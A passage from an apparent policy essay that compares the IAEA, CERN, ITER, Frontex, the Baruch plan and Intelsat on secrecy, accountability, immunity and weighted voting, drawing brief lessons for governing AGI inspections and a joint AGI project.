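Amano was probably right about the law, and he treated both parliaments alike. If a director general showed one country's arrangement to another country's legislators, governments would soon refuse to sign any. But the members of Congress mainly wanted to know how the agency would collect the samples and prevent tampering. An answer would have revealed nothing about how to build a bomb, and if the procedure was as sound as Amano said, describing it would have been his best defence. Paragraph 5 does not distinguish between a state's secrets and the agency's methods of checking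 them.

### Did inspection data reach Iran's enemies?

In 2025 Iran and the agency accused each other of a breach. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reported that the agency's confidential report of 31 May referred to "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, these included questions that inspectors planned to ask, which could let an inspected state prepare its answers or the site in advance.

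In June Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, announced that Iran had obtained secret Israeli files. The Jerusalem Post found that some of the documents Iran published were public records of Grossi's visits. After the bombing, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation, and the inspectors left on 4 July, according to Iran International. The next day Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of parliament, accused Grossi of giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel had killed in June. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported the accusation and Iran's decision to bar Grossi from the country. In a televised address in late September, Khatib said the Israeli files contained personal details of Grossi and his family, and alleged that Israel had spied on the agency, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes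 Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*.

The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that November that Grossi had called the claim that his agency helped Israel "lies" and had said the bombed sites were publicly well known. This is a good answer about the sites, most of which Iran had declared years before, but it does not cover the scientists. Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, which is sympathetic to Iran, records that he separately denied any leak of information used to target them. Israel also had other sources. In 2018 its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive, which gave the agency much of its own information about Iran's past work.

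The documents that Iran published did not prove its charge, but outsiders cannot settle the matter because the files that would clear the agency, such as lists of who opened which document, are also confidential. Israel could have obtained inspection data by spying on the agency without inside help, and could have read the restricted reports without spying at all. Iran repeated the accusation in November 2026, when its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, called Grossi an "obedient agent" of its adversaries, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet hostile to Israel.

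### Arguments for and against secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that inspectors depend on the cooperation of the state they inspect. Iran's government used the alleged leaks to justify keeping inspectors out, and although the bombing gave it a stronger motive, other governments also worry about leaks. Some of their worries are commercial. Inspectors visit fuel plants in Germany and Japan that compete for customers, and the operators would resist if rivals could read about their processes. To protect companies, the US nuclear regulator considers separately whether to withhold their data from the public and whether to let the data be physically transferred to the IAEA. Iran's agreement also allows it to keep its most sensitive plant designs in the country, where inspectors may examine them but not take them away.

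Publishing inspection findings could also help states that want nuclear weapons. A description of an enrichment plant detailed enough to prove a breach might teach another government how to build such a plant. Since 2025 there has been a third danger, that attackers could use a published list of buildings and stocks to choose targets.

Because the IAEA's detailed inspection findings are secret, voters and parliaments must take its conclusions on trust, even though these can lead to sanctions and may help to justify war. In 2003 the agency's inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, relying on intelligence that proved wrong. The inspectors could state their conclusion in public, so citizens who opposed the war could quote it. It would be harder for a government to mislead voters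 if they could regularly see what the inspectors had found.

Secrecy also gives some governments an advantage over others. A state with satellites and spies can compare the IAEA's findings with its own evidence and leak the passages that suit it. Most members receive the same report but have nothing to check it against. The ECB knows much more about the banks it supervises than any outsider does, whereas some of the governments that receive an IAEA report supplied part of the evidence in it.

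### Partial remedies

The Board already releases the annual statement and many reports on Iran, but members have to ask each time, as Australia did in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). The Board could reverse the default, so that a report on a suspected breach became public when the meeting opened unless a majority voted to withhold particular passages. Iran would object, since it argues that under paragraph 5 the Board may publish only summaries, and only if the inspected state agrees. The text partly supports this reading, but a rule that let a suspected state veto publication of the evidence would be hard to defend. The Statute also obliges the Board to report any non-compliance to all members and to the UN, which it cannot do without describing the breach.

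In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), Amano explained to the Board how his staff planned inspections and reached conclusions. The agency marked the document "For official use only". Publishing the general method would let outsiders ask whether the agency had applied it equally to an American ally and an American enemy. Inspectors would still have to conceal the timing of unannounced visits. The agency could also resume reporting how often it meets its goals at each type of plant, without identifying countries, as it did for the Board in 2000.

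**Independent satellite analysis.** The agency relies on commercial satellite images, 936 of which it acquired in 2018, and anyone with enough money can buy similar ones. It has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, so its annual reports on the country depend on images and public information, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Independent researchers can therefore check those reports fairly well. *Improving data access and credibility in low information environments*, from the Open Nuclear Network, a research programme, proposes combining satellite images with photographs from North Korean propaganda and reports by third parties. This method works best for monitoring construction and worst for tracking enriched uranium, which matters most. For example, an analyst can count the lorries outside the Isfahan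 tunnels but cannot see what is in them.

**Review by cleared outsiders.** Iran's letter proposed a commission to monitor how the agency protects secrets and settle disputes about breaches, following the example of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The proposal served Iran's interest, but such a commission could also have tested Iran's 2025 accusations. Although Iran did not suggest it, the commission could also read the evidence behind a disputed finding and publish its opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The European Court of Auditors does something similar with the ECB's bank files, which it reads on the ECB's premises. Choosing the members would be difficult because experts with security clearance usually got it from a government that already has a position on Iran.

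### What an inspectorate could publish

The IAEA could publish much of what it withholds without harming anyone. It could report whether inspectors got into each site they asked to visit, how long a state took to answer their questions, which goals they met, and how they verified that samples were authentic. In June 2025 it published frequent updates on the damage to bombed Iranian sites and the radiation risk, because people living nearby needed them. Quantities of nuclear material by country are also mostly safe to publish, and a state that objects could be required to give its reasons in public.

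The agency should never publish plant designs, details of how to enrich uranium or shape it for a weapon, the names of scientists, or the identity of informants. The location of a uranium store is a harder case. The Board needs to know it, and the public has an interest in knowing if inspectors have lost track of the uranium, but nobody outside the agency needs the coordinates while someone is threatening to bomb the site.

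An AGI authority could separate public from secret findings in much the same way. It could publish which tests it ran on a model, which threshold the model passed, and whether the company gave inspectors full access. It would have to withhold the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the techniques that made it give dangerous instructions, and the layout of a data centre's defences. It could publish a weakness once the developer had fixed it. Under the nuclear agreements, inspection findings stay secret unless the inspected state consents to publication. The founders of an AGI authority could instead make publication the rule and list the permitted secrets in the treaty, with a time limit for each. They would have to do so before the first inspection, because governments that have let inspectors in under a promise of secrecy have little reason to give up that promise.

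## CERN, ITER and Frontex as bodies that operate rather than regulate

Some international bodies do the risky work themselves, unlike the IAEA, whose inspectors do not run the enrichment plants they inspect. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine reached. ITER, which belongs to the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Frontex, the EU's border agency, patrols the external borders and organises flights that remove people from the EU.

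An operator has to judge risks that it creates itself. Its managers want the work to go ahead, its staff have built careers on it, and outsiders depend on them for the facts. A private company in this position usually has an inspector above it, and people it harms can sue. An international operator may have neither, because governments often give it immunity, so national courts cannot hear cases against it. Immunity stops the country that hosts a laboratory from using its courts to control an institution that belongs to twenty governments, but it also stops neighbours who fear the laboratory from suing there.

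### CERN's Council and its immunity

The CERN Council consists of delegates from the member states, which numbered 20 when the Large Hadron Collider started up. Each state has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority. The Council appoints the director-general and takes advice from a Scientific Policy Committee of outside scientists. It has real power over the laboratory, but its members joined CERN to do particle physics, and by 2008 the collider took up almost the whole programme.

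CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland protect it from lawsuits there and make its buildings and archives inviolable. A 2004 protocol gives it immunity in its member states' courts for its official activities. CERN must offer private parties some way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but it controls the form. French and Swiss regulators oversee radiation protection at the site jointly with CERN under a 2010 agreement. But no authority sets binding safety standards for particle accelerators in general, as Johnson (2009) pointed out in the law review article *The Black Hole Case*.

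### The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider

The collider is a 27-kilometre underground ring where two beams of protons collide head-on. Some theories in which space has extra dimensions predicted that these collisions might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but a few scientists disagreed. One of them, Otto Rössler, a German pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole might survive, grow, and destroy the Earth slightly more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. In 2008 several people went to court to try to stop the collisions.

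| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US federal court in Hawaii | An environmental impact statement from the US government, which helped to fund the collider | The judge dismissed the case because American involvement was too slight for the environmental statute to apply |
| District court in Zurich | Protection for the plaintiff's life from CERN's experiment | The case failed because of CERN's immunity |
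| European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg | Interim measures to halt the start, in an application against Austria | The court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons |
| German administrative courts, then the Federal Constitutional Court | An order that Germany use its powers under international law to limit the collision energy | The courts refused |

The judge in Hawaii, Helen Gillmor, treated the plaintiffs respectfully. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics. Even if the plaintiffs had won, American involvement would only have paused while officials wrote the statement.

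In Germany, as in the disputes over the ECB's bond purchases, a citizen could not sue the international body and had to argue that her own government had failed to act. The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2010) held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must step in. Scientists must in practice rule out an "apocalyptic" outcome before a research project goes ahead. If experts can explain how a catastrophe might happen and cannot fully rule it out, a state taking part in the project must withdraw.

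That standard is strict, but the court left the government to apply it. Judges check whether officials have gathered the evidence and assessed it responsibly, because a court cannot settle a scientific controversy. A critic must also show how the harm would come about. It is not enough that nobody has disproved a theory, since no large experiment could ever start on that basis. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that the complainant could not coherently explain what would lead to the disaster she feared.

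The Bundestag's research service examined the question separately in Lübbert (2008), *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, written by a physicist on its staff. But after a later case in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state's justice ministry cited CERN's own safety reports to argue that a hazard was impossible, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. The courts relied on the government, the government relied on the prevailing scientific opinion, and much of the detailed work behind that opinion came from CERN.

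### Who wrote the safety review

CERN's management commissioned the 2008 safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), from five physicists. Four of them worked in CERN's theory division, according to the report's first page. The fifth worked at a Russian institute, although Johnson noted that an earlier version of the report also gave him a CERN affiliation. A panel that reported in 2003 had only one member from CERN.

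Their main argument concerns cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth. A cosmic ray hits something that is nearly at rest, so it needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a head-on collision in the collider. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays of at least that energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth per second. Multiplied by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years, this gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The collider was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ in its two largest detectors over their planned lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore already caused about 100,000 times as many such collisions on Earth without destroying it.

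This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray throws its products forward at great speed. A black hole made this way might pass through the planet if it had no electric charge, while one made in a head-on collision might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for denser objects that would stop even a fast black hole. They found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, with the right mass, age and magnetic field. All eight still exist, so either such black holes do not form or they do no harm.

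Mangano worked at CERN and sat on the panel that relied on this paper. Giddings worked at the University of California, but CERN had already granted him the visiting post he held in 2009.

### How a court could treat a small risk of catastrophe

Johnson asked what a judge should do if a case against the collider got past the question of jurisdiction, though he did not expect the collider to destroy the world and did not want to stop it. He thought this could happen because CERN's immunity does not reach the United States, and a laboratory near Chicago processes part of the collider's data. An American court may halt an activity before trial if the plaintiffs raise "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. The end of the world easily meets the second condition, so the difficulty is deciding whether the questions are serious.

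Cost-benefit analysis does not help much. Judge Richard Posner had tried it on an older American collider, subtracting the expected loss, meaning the probability of catastrophe times its cost, from the ordinary gains:

- Posner: $2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (1 in 1 million × $500 trillion) = a loss of $0.1 billion.
- Johnson, with guesses that he considered equally reasonable: $3.0 billion − $1.7 billion − (1 in 1 million × $180 trillion) = a gain of $1.1 billion.

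A judge who puts an infinite value on the Earth would have to forbid any experiment with a probability above zero of destroying it. Expert witnesses are not much help either, because almost everyone who understands the physics belongs to the community whose judgement is in dispute.

Johnson found a precedent in an American case from 1946. A coal company's mining threatened to bring down a mountainside on a railway. The trial judge thought that a slide was unlikely to hit a train, but the appeal court reversed him because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". From this Johnson concluded that courts can stop an activity merely because it is unreasonably dangerous. He proposed that they examine how the scientists reached their conclusion, along four lines:

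1. **The theory.** A new or fast-changing theory deserves less confidence. In 1999 physicists said that colliders were too weak to make black holes. Theorists undermined this two years later. The 2003 panel relied on evaporation, which some physicists then questioned, and in 2008 the white dwarfs became the decisive evidence. Johnson returned to this history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).
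2. **The calculations.** Competent people make mistakes. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 known as Castle Bravo was about three times as powerful as its designers predicted, because they had overlooked the effect of one form of lithium.
3. **Psychology and culture.** People who have spent billions and much of their careers on a machine may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous, and a close-knit field may punish doubters.
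4. **Conflicts of interest.** Johnson wrote that it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel of its own employees.

A judge could compel testimony and documents on all four, and could stop the experiment on any of them.

*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) collected the replies. CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, said that the Council had to endorse everything the laboratory did and that the 2008 study had been peer reviewed. John Ellis, one of the five reviewers, said that such safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although the public had a right to see the arguments. He compared Johnson's article to the prosecution's case in a television courtroom drama, and did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab in the United States, feared that a trial would reward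 "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact".

The physicists have the better case about black holes. Ellis and his colleagues still expected them to evaporate, and the white dwarfs gave them a second argument when critics attacked the first, so the changing rationale is less alarming than Johnson's history suggests. The collider has run close to its full energy since 2015, but those years without incident add little evidence of safety, because Giddings and Mangano calculate that even a dangerous black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. Johnson's test also has a serious flaw, because it could reject a sound safety case when nearly every small field of experts is close-knit and believes in its work.

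His complaint about independence is harder to dismiss. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* points out that the outside scientists on the Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the 2008 report, but those scientists advise CERN, which was about to start the machine. Physicists also cannot decide alone how much risk is tolerable. Johnson, citing the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, reported that a review of the American collider had treated a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth as "comfortable". Kent wanted independent experts to assess such experiments before anyone builds them, against a limit on risk agreed in advance. This would be better than asking a judge to look for groupthink after the machine is finished.

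The collider did break down in 2008, though the lawsuits had not concerned this kind of failure. A faulty electrical connection let a large amount of helium escape, and the force tore part of the machine from its anchors in the floor. Repairs took more than a year.

### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER also has immunity, but its founding agreement of 2006 requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, public health and the environment. France therefore treats the reactor much like one of its own nuclear installations. ITER needed a French licence to build it and received one in 2012. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN (part of the new regulator ASNR since 2025), could inspect the site and forbid the next stage of work.

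ASN did this through hold points, steps that the operator may not take without its approval. In November 2013 it set one for welding the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place. The welding is considered irreversible, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. ITER asked for approval in March 2020, and ASN found that the design of the vessel and its equipment was not yet advanced enough.

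On 25 January 2022, a week before its deadline, the regulator, ASN, wrote that it could not lift the hold on tokamak assembly. It wanted more modelling to show that the concrete slab under the reactor would safely carry the actual weight in extreme conditions, and a better explanation of the maps predicting radiation levels where people would work. It was also concerned about the first vessel sections, whose dimensions did not match the design. ASN asked ITER to submit a new file with the finished design and all the evidence. ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* described such requests as a normal part of the process for a first-of-a-kind machine.

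Later that year ITER found that the edges of the vessel sections were too misshapen for its automated welding tools to work properly, and that the pipes of the thermal shield, a cooled layer between the vessel and the magnets, also needed repair. ITER had planned to correct the vessel inside the assembly pit, but because of the pipes it had to take out the section already installed there, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. This repair would probably have been much harder if the welders had started in February.

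ASN had no say over whether ITER was well managed or good value. For that, the member governments rely on the ITER Council and on outside assessors, who can only advise. In 2013 assessors led by William Madia, a former director of an American national laboratory, urged the Council to change the director-general sooner, cut the number of senior managers and draw up a realistic schedule. The governments kept the report confidential until The New Yorker obtained it. A new director-general took over in 2015, but the schedule adopted the next year was again too optimistic, as the revision that ITER (2024) presented shows:

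| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief low-energy test | 2025 | Dropped |
| Start of research operation | No equivalent | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The new plan adds about €5 billion to the cost. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted that "some things could have been foreseen a little bit better", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. In a presentation on the new plan, Alain Becoulet of ITER listed late deliveries, poor quality, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans" among the reasons. Madia's team had warned about unrealistic plans 11 years earlier. The Council could continue without acting on its assessors' advice, but ITER needed the regulator's approval to proceed.

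French regulation of ITER protects the people who live near the site and would suffer most from an accident. Voters in India and the United States help to pay for the reactor but cannot influence the regulator. The regulator is itself insulated from ministers, who may not instruct its commissioners, but it did not build the reactor and gains nothing from an early start.

### Frontex and divided responsibility

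In a Frontex joint operation, the host state, such as Greece, is in command, and officers sent by other countries follow its instructions. Frontex agrees the plan with the host, coordinates the operation, pays for much of it, and contributes aircraft and, more recently, its own officers. If an officer mistreats someone, Frontex can reply that the host state gave the orders. The host can point to the plan it agreed with Frontex, and the officer's home government can say that the officer was under foreign command.

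The most serious complaints against Frontex concern pushbacks, in which officers force people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. EU law forbids refoulement, the return of people to a country where they face persecution. Several investigations, including one by the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, reported Frontex's involvement in pushbacks (Lourenço, 2026, *Addressing the Accountability Gap*). The OLAF report, which journalists published in October 2022, described how managers kept information from the agency's fundamental rights officer and moved a surveillance aircraft away from an area where it might have recorded pushbacks. Frontex's director, Fabrice Leggeri, had resigned that April, after OLAF finished its investigation.

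That October, the European Parliament refused to grant Frontex "discharge" for 2020. Discharge is Parliament's yearly formal approval of how an EU body spent its budget. A refusal embarrasses an agency but carries no automatic penalty, and this one came two years after the spending and six months after the director left. Parliament has more leverage through its role in setting the next budget, but cutting money for border surveillance can also hurt people whom Frontex's aircraft might have found at sea.

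Most members of Frontex's management board are officials from national border authorities, and two come from the Commission. The states that host operations therefore help to supervise the agency's conduct during them. The director can suspend an operation over serious rights violations. Frontex did so in Hungary in January 2021, after the Court of Justice had ruled against Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers, but it continued to operate in Greece.

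### Can anyone sue Frontex?

A claim for damages in the EU courts is in practice the only legal remedy against Frontex, as Verfassungsblog's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2026) explains. Two cases brought by Syrians tested this remedy. The Meroni rule does not help in either case, because it limits an agency's policy choices and the dispute is about what happened to particular people.

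A couple and their four children landed on the Greek island of Milos in October 2016 and asked for protection. A few days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Turkey. The family sued Frontex, and in 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the claim, reasoning that Frontex does not decide who may stay and so could not have caused the harm. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice largely set that judgment aside. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025), Frontex must check that a written, enforceable return decision exists for everyone a state wants to put on a joint return flight. If officers violate passengers' rights during the flight, Frontex may be liable as well as the host state.

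Alaa Hamoudi says he was the victim of a pushback in the Aegean Sea while Frontex was patrolling nearby. The General Court dismissed his claim against Frontex because he had not proved it. People on a raft rarely have documents showing who put them there, but Frontex may have the flight records. In December, the Court of Justice held that a claimant needs only prima facie evidence, enough to make the account plausible, and that the General Court must then investigate.

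Both cases went back to the General Court. By March 2026 no court had held Frontex liable, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026). By then the Syrian family had waited more than nine years. The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against Greece or Italy but not against Frontex, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court also recently declared a case against Italy inadmissible. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), that decision and the two Frontex judgments together illustrate how fragmented responsibility for border control remains.

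The judgments weaken the excuse that someone else was in charge. Courts can also easily enforce a duty to check for a document, because they only have to establish whether the document exists. But a damages claim comes after the deportation, and few deported people will bring one.

### Who can stop the work

| | CERN | ITER | Frontex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk? | Mostly CERN's own physicists, with advice from outside scientists | ITER, then the French regulator | The agency and the host state |
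| What can an outsider do in court? | Very little in Europe, because of immunity | Challenge the French regulator's decisions in French courts | Claim damages in the EU courts |
| Which outside body can stop the work in advance? | None | The French regulator | None, unless the host state ends the operation |

ITER has the strongest outside check because a party that did not need the project to succeed could refuse permission before an irreversible step. CERN's physicists were probably right and ITER's engineers were partly wrong, but who could refuse permission matters more than either result, because CERN would have started its collider on the same evidence even if the reviewers had made a mistake.

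A joint project to build AGI could copy the ITER clause. The project's founding treaty could waive immunity on safety questions and list the steps that need a regulator's approval, such as starting a training run above a certain size, connecting a model to outside networks or giving member states copies of it. But France had decades of experience with reactors before ITER arrived, whereas few countries have a regulator that could check an AI laboratory's safety case without the laboratory's help.

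The ITER model also relies on the regulator's country bearing most of the risk. A nuclear accident at the site would mainly harm people in France, but an AGI that escaped control could harm people everywhere. The host government might also want the technology badly enough to press its regulator to approve it. The founders of an AGI project would need a second international body, with its own staff and budget, to approve the project's work. The project's member states could not be allowed to overrule that body's refusal by the same vote that funds the work.

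## Joint ownership and weighted votes in the Atomic Development Authority plan and Intelsat

CERN and ITER mainly produce knowledge, so their members rarely have to decide who owns something valuable or dangerous. The planners of two other bodies had to settle that question. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the plants that could produce material for bombs, but governments never created it. In 1964 a group of mostly Western governments founded Intelsat, which owned the first commercial communications satellites and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. Its members turned it into a company 37 years later.

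### Owning the dangerous steps

The American plan came from five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency. They worked for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the view that inspection could not reliably stop governments that ran their own reactors from diverting nuclear material to bombs. A reactor that makes power can also make plutonium for bombs, so even if governments promised to use their reactors peacefully, inspectors would have to work out what each one intended.

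The consultants proposed moving the dangerous steps from national to international control. If only an international authority may lawfully mine uranium, any other mine is a violation as soon as it opens, and nobody has to establish its purpose. They also thought an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind the technology and miss new dangers. The authority would therefore do its own research, and only it could research atomic explosives.

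The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and operating power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contains additives that make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that the authority would still produce about half of all atomic power, because only its plants could make the fuel for the licensed power stations.

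The consultants expected any UN guard defending this property to be little more than a token, and proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on their own territory. The consultants thought the seizure would also serve as a warning, because the government would need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war.

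### What the public was offered

In its chapter on organisation, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the authority the instrument of "the nations and peoples" of the world. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as congressional committees and the budget office oversee American agencies. The authority would keep governments informed, stay in regular contact with them through licensing, and recruit staff from many countries. The consultants acknowledged that these measures would need very careful design, but did not expect insurmountable difficulties.

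The comparison with Congress is weak because voters elect the members of congressional committees but not those of the Security Council, whose Soviet member answered to Stalin. The chapter gives parliaments no role. It provides for payment to nations and companies for raw materials the authority takes over, but does not mention a court where they could dispute the price. It also does not specify how many votes each country would have.

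The report also left open who could change the line between dangerous and safe activities. Governments might have to approve some changes and a UN organ others, while the authority's own staff could make the rest. The consultants knew this would be hard, because the line would shift as the science changed. The best protection they offered the public was a limit on the authority's scope. The charter was to define as much as possible in advance, and the authority was to monopolise only what security required.

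### Baruch's veto clause and Gromyko's ban

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added the threat of sanctions against countries that broke the rules. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, listed offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and obstructing its work. Baruch wanted no Security Council veto to protect a state that had broken the agreement, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate".

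The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Baruch made even this promise subject to American constitutional processes, which meant the Senate could reject the treaty. Ratification was one of the few points where elected legislators would have had a say.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) summarised his draft convention, whose signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, ban their production and possession, and destroy all stocks within three months. A committee would consider policing and sanctions. The Americans would thus have given up their bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

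The Soviet Union objected mainly to majority rule in Baruch's plan. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the control body's majority might take one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on the majority's goodwill. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report of the debate, adds that he refused to let the authority interfere in a country's economic life. He insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could punish violators.

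His fear of being outvoted was reasonable. On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission had adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Under the text that Gromyko sent to Moscow (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*), the same commission would decide when each stage of the transition was complete, so the majority that had just outvoted the Soviet Union would have judged when the Americans had to hand over their plants and bombs. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Baruch offered to every delegation, the consultants had also assured American readers that their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down midway.

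Better terms would probably not have changed the outcome. According to historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system. The proposal answered the charge that the Soviet Union opposed all verification, without letting a majority overrule the Soviet Union.

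The Security Council had to approve the plan, so the Soviet Union could veto any limit on its own veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates had already called Baruch's clause "unrealistic" in private. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, although debate continued into 1948. Dividing votes by contribution would not have helped, because the United States had the plants and the knowledge and would have held an even larger share.

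### Intelsat and the American majority

Intelsat's founders openly accepted American predominance and wrote it into the voting rules. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to develop a global satellite system. Telephone companies and the general public each bought about half of its shares, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors.

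Comsat could not run the satellite system alone, because a link between New York and Paris needs a ground station at each end and a state monopoly ran the telephones in most of Europe. On 20 August 1964 governments opened two interim agreements for signature in Washington, one between states and one between the bodies that would invest, such as Comsat and the British Post Office. Each investor received a quota, roughly in line with its expected share of international telephone traffic. Comsat had 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5%.

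An Intelsat member's quota set both what it paid and how many votes it had on the governing committee. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, and existing members gave up that share in proportion to their own. Comsat started with 61%, so its quota could fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%, which was enough to win any routine vote alone.

Important questions, such as the choice of satellites or the budget, needed a majority that exceeded the largest member's vote by 12.5 percentage points. At first this meant 73.5% of the votes. Comsat could not reach that share with only Canada, Japan and Australia, so it needed some European support. The other members could not reach it without Comsat, even if they all voted together. A country with a quota below 1.5% had no seat unless it joined others to reach that figure.

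As the system's manager, Comsat also designed the satellites, placed the contracts and ran the system on behalf of all the members. It therefore prepared many of the proposals, cast the largest vote on them and carried out the decisions, while owing a duty to its own shareholders. Partners complained that American manufacturers got most of the work, though this was partly unavoidable because few companies elsewhere could build such satellites. The arrangement did produce results quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered all three major oceans by mid-1969.

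### The definitive agreements

The 1964 agreements were interim, and the founders had set a date for replacing them. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the beginning of 1969, and a conference opened in Washington that February. The Americans wanted to keep votes tied to investment and to keep Comsat as manager. Many European and developing countries wanted an international staff and a limit on the largest member's power. The negotiations lasted more than two years. The new agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force on 12 February 1973.

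| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision-making body | A committee of investors | A Board of Governors, elected or appointed by investors |
| Basis of votes | Fixed quotas | Investment shares that followed each member's use of the system |
| Largest member's votes | Never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's vote plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors except up to three |
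| Bodies with equal votes | None | An Assembly of Parties for governments and a Meeting of Signatories for investors |
| Manager | Comsat | An international executive, with Comsat under contract for the first six years |

The United States lost its automatic majority and its absolute veto. With 40% of the votes, it could block a two-thirds majority unless nearly every other governor agreed. Small states could group together to get a governor even when their combined investment was tiny. Each also gained a vote equal to America's in the Assembly, but on most matters the Assembly could only state its views to the Board, which controlled the contracts and the money. The agreement required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so a call to a small island did not cost more just because few people made one.

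The most lasting change was perhaps the link between votes and use. As other countries used satellites more, their shares grew, and by the mid-1980s the American share was down to roughly a quarter. The IAEA's members have never agreed on how to measure which states deserve a reserved seat, whereas Intelsat had a crude but workable measure that let power shift without another treaty.

### Privatisation in 2001

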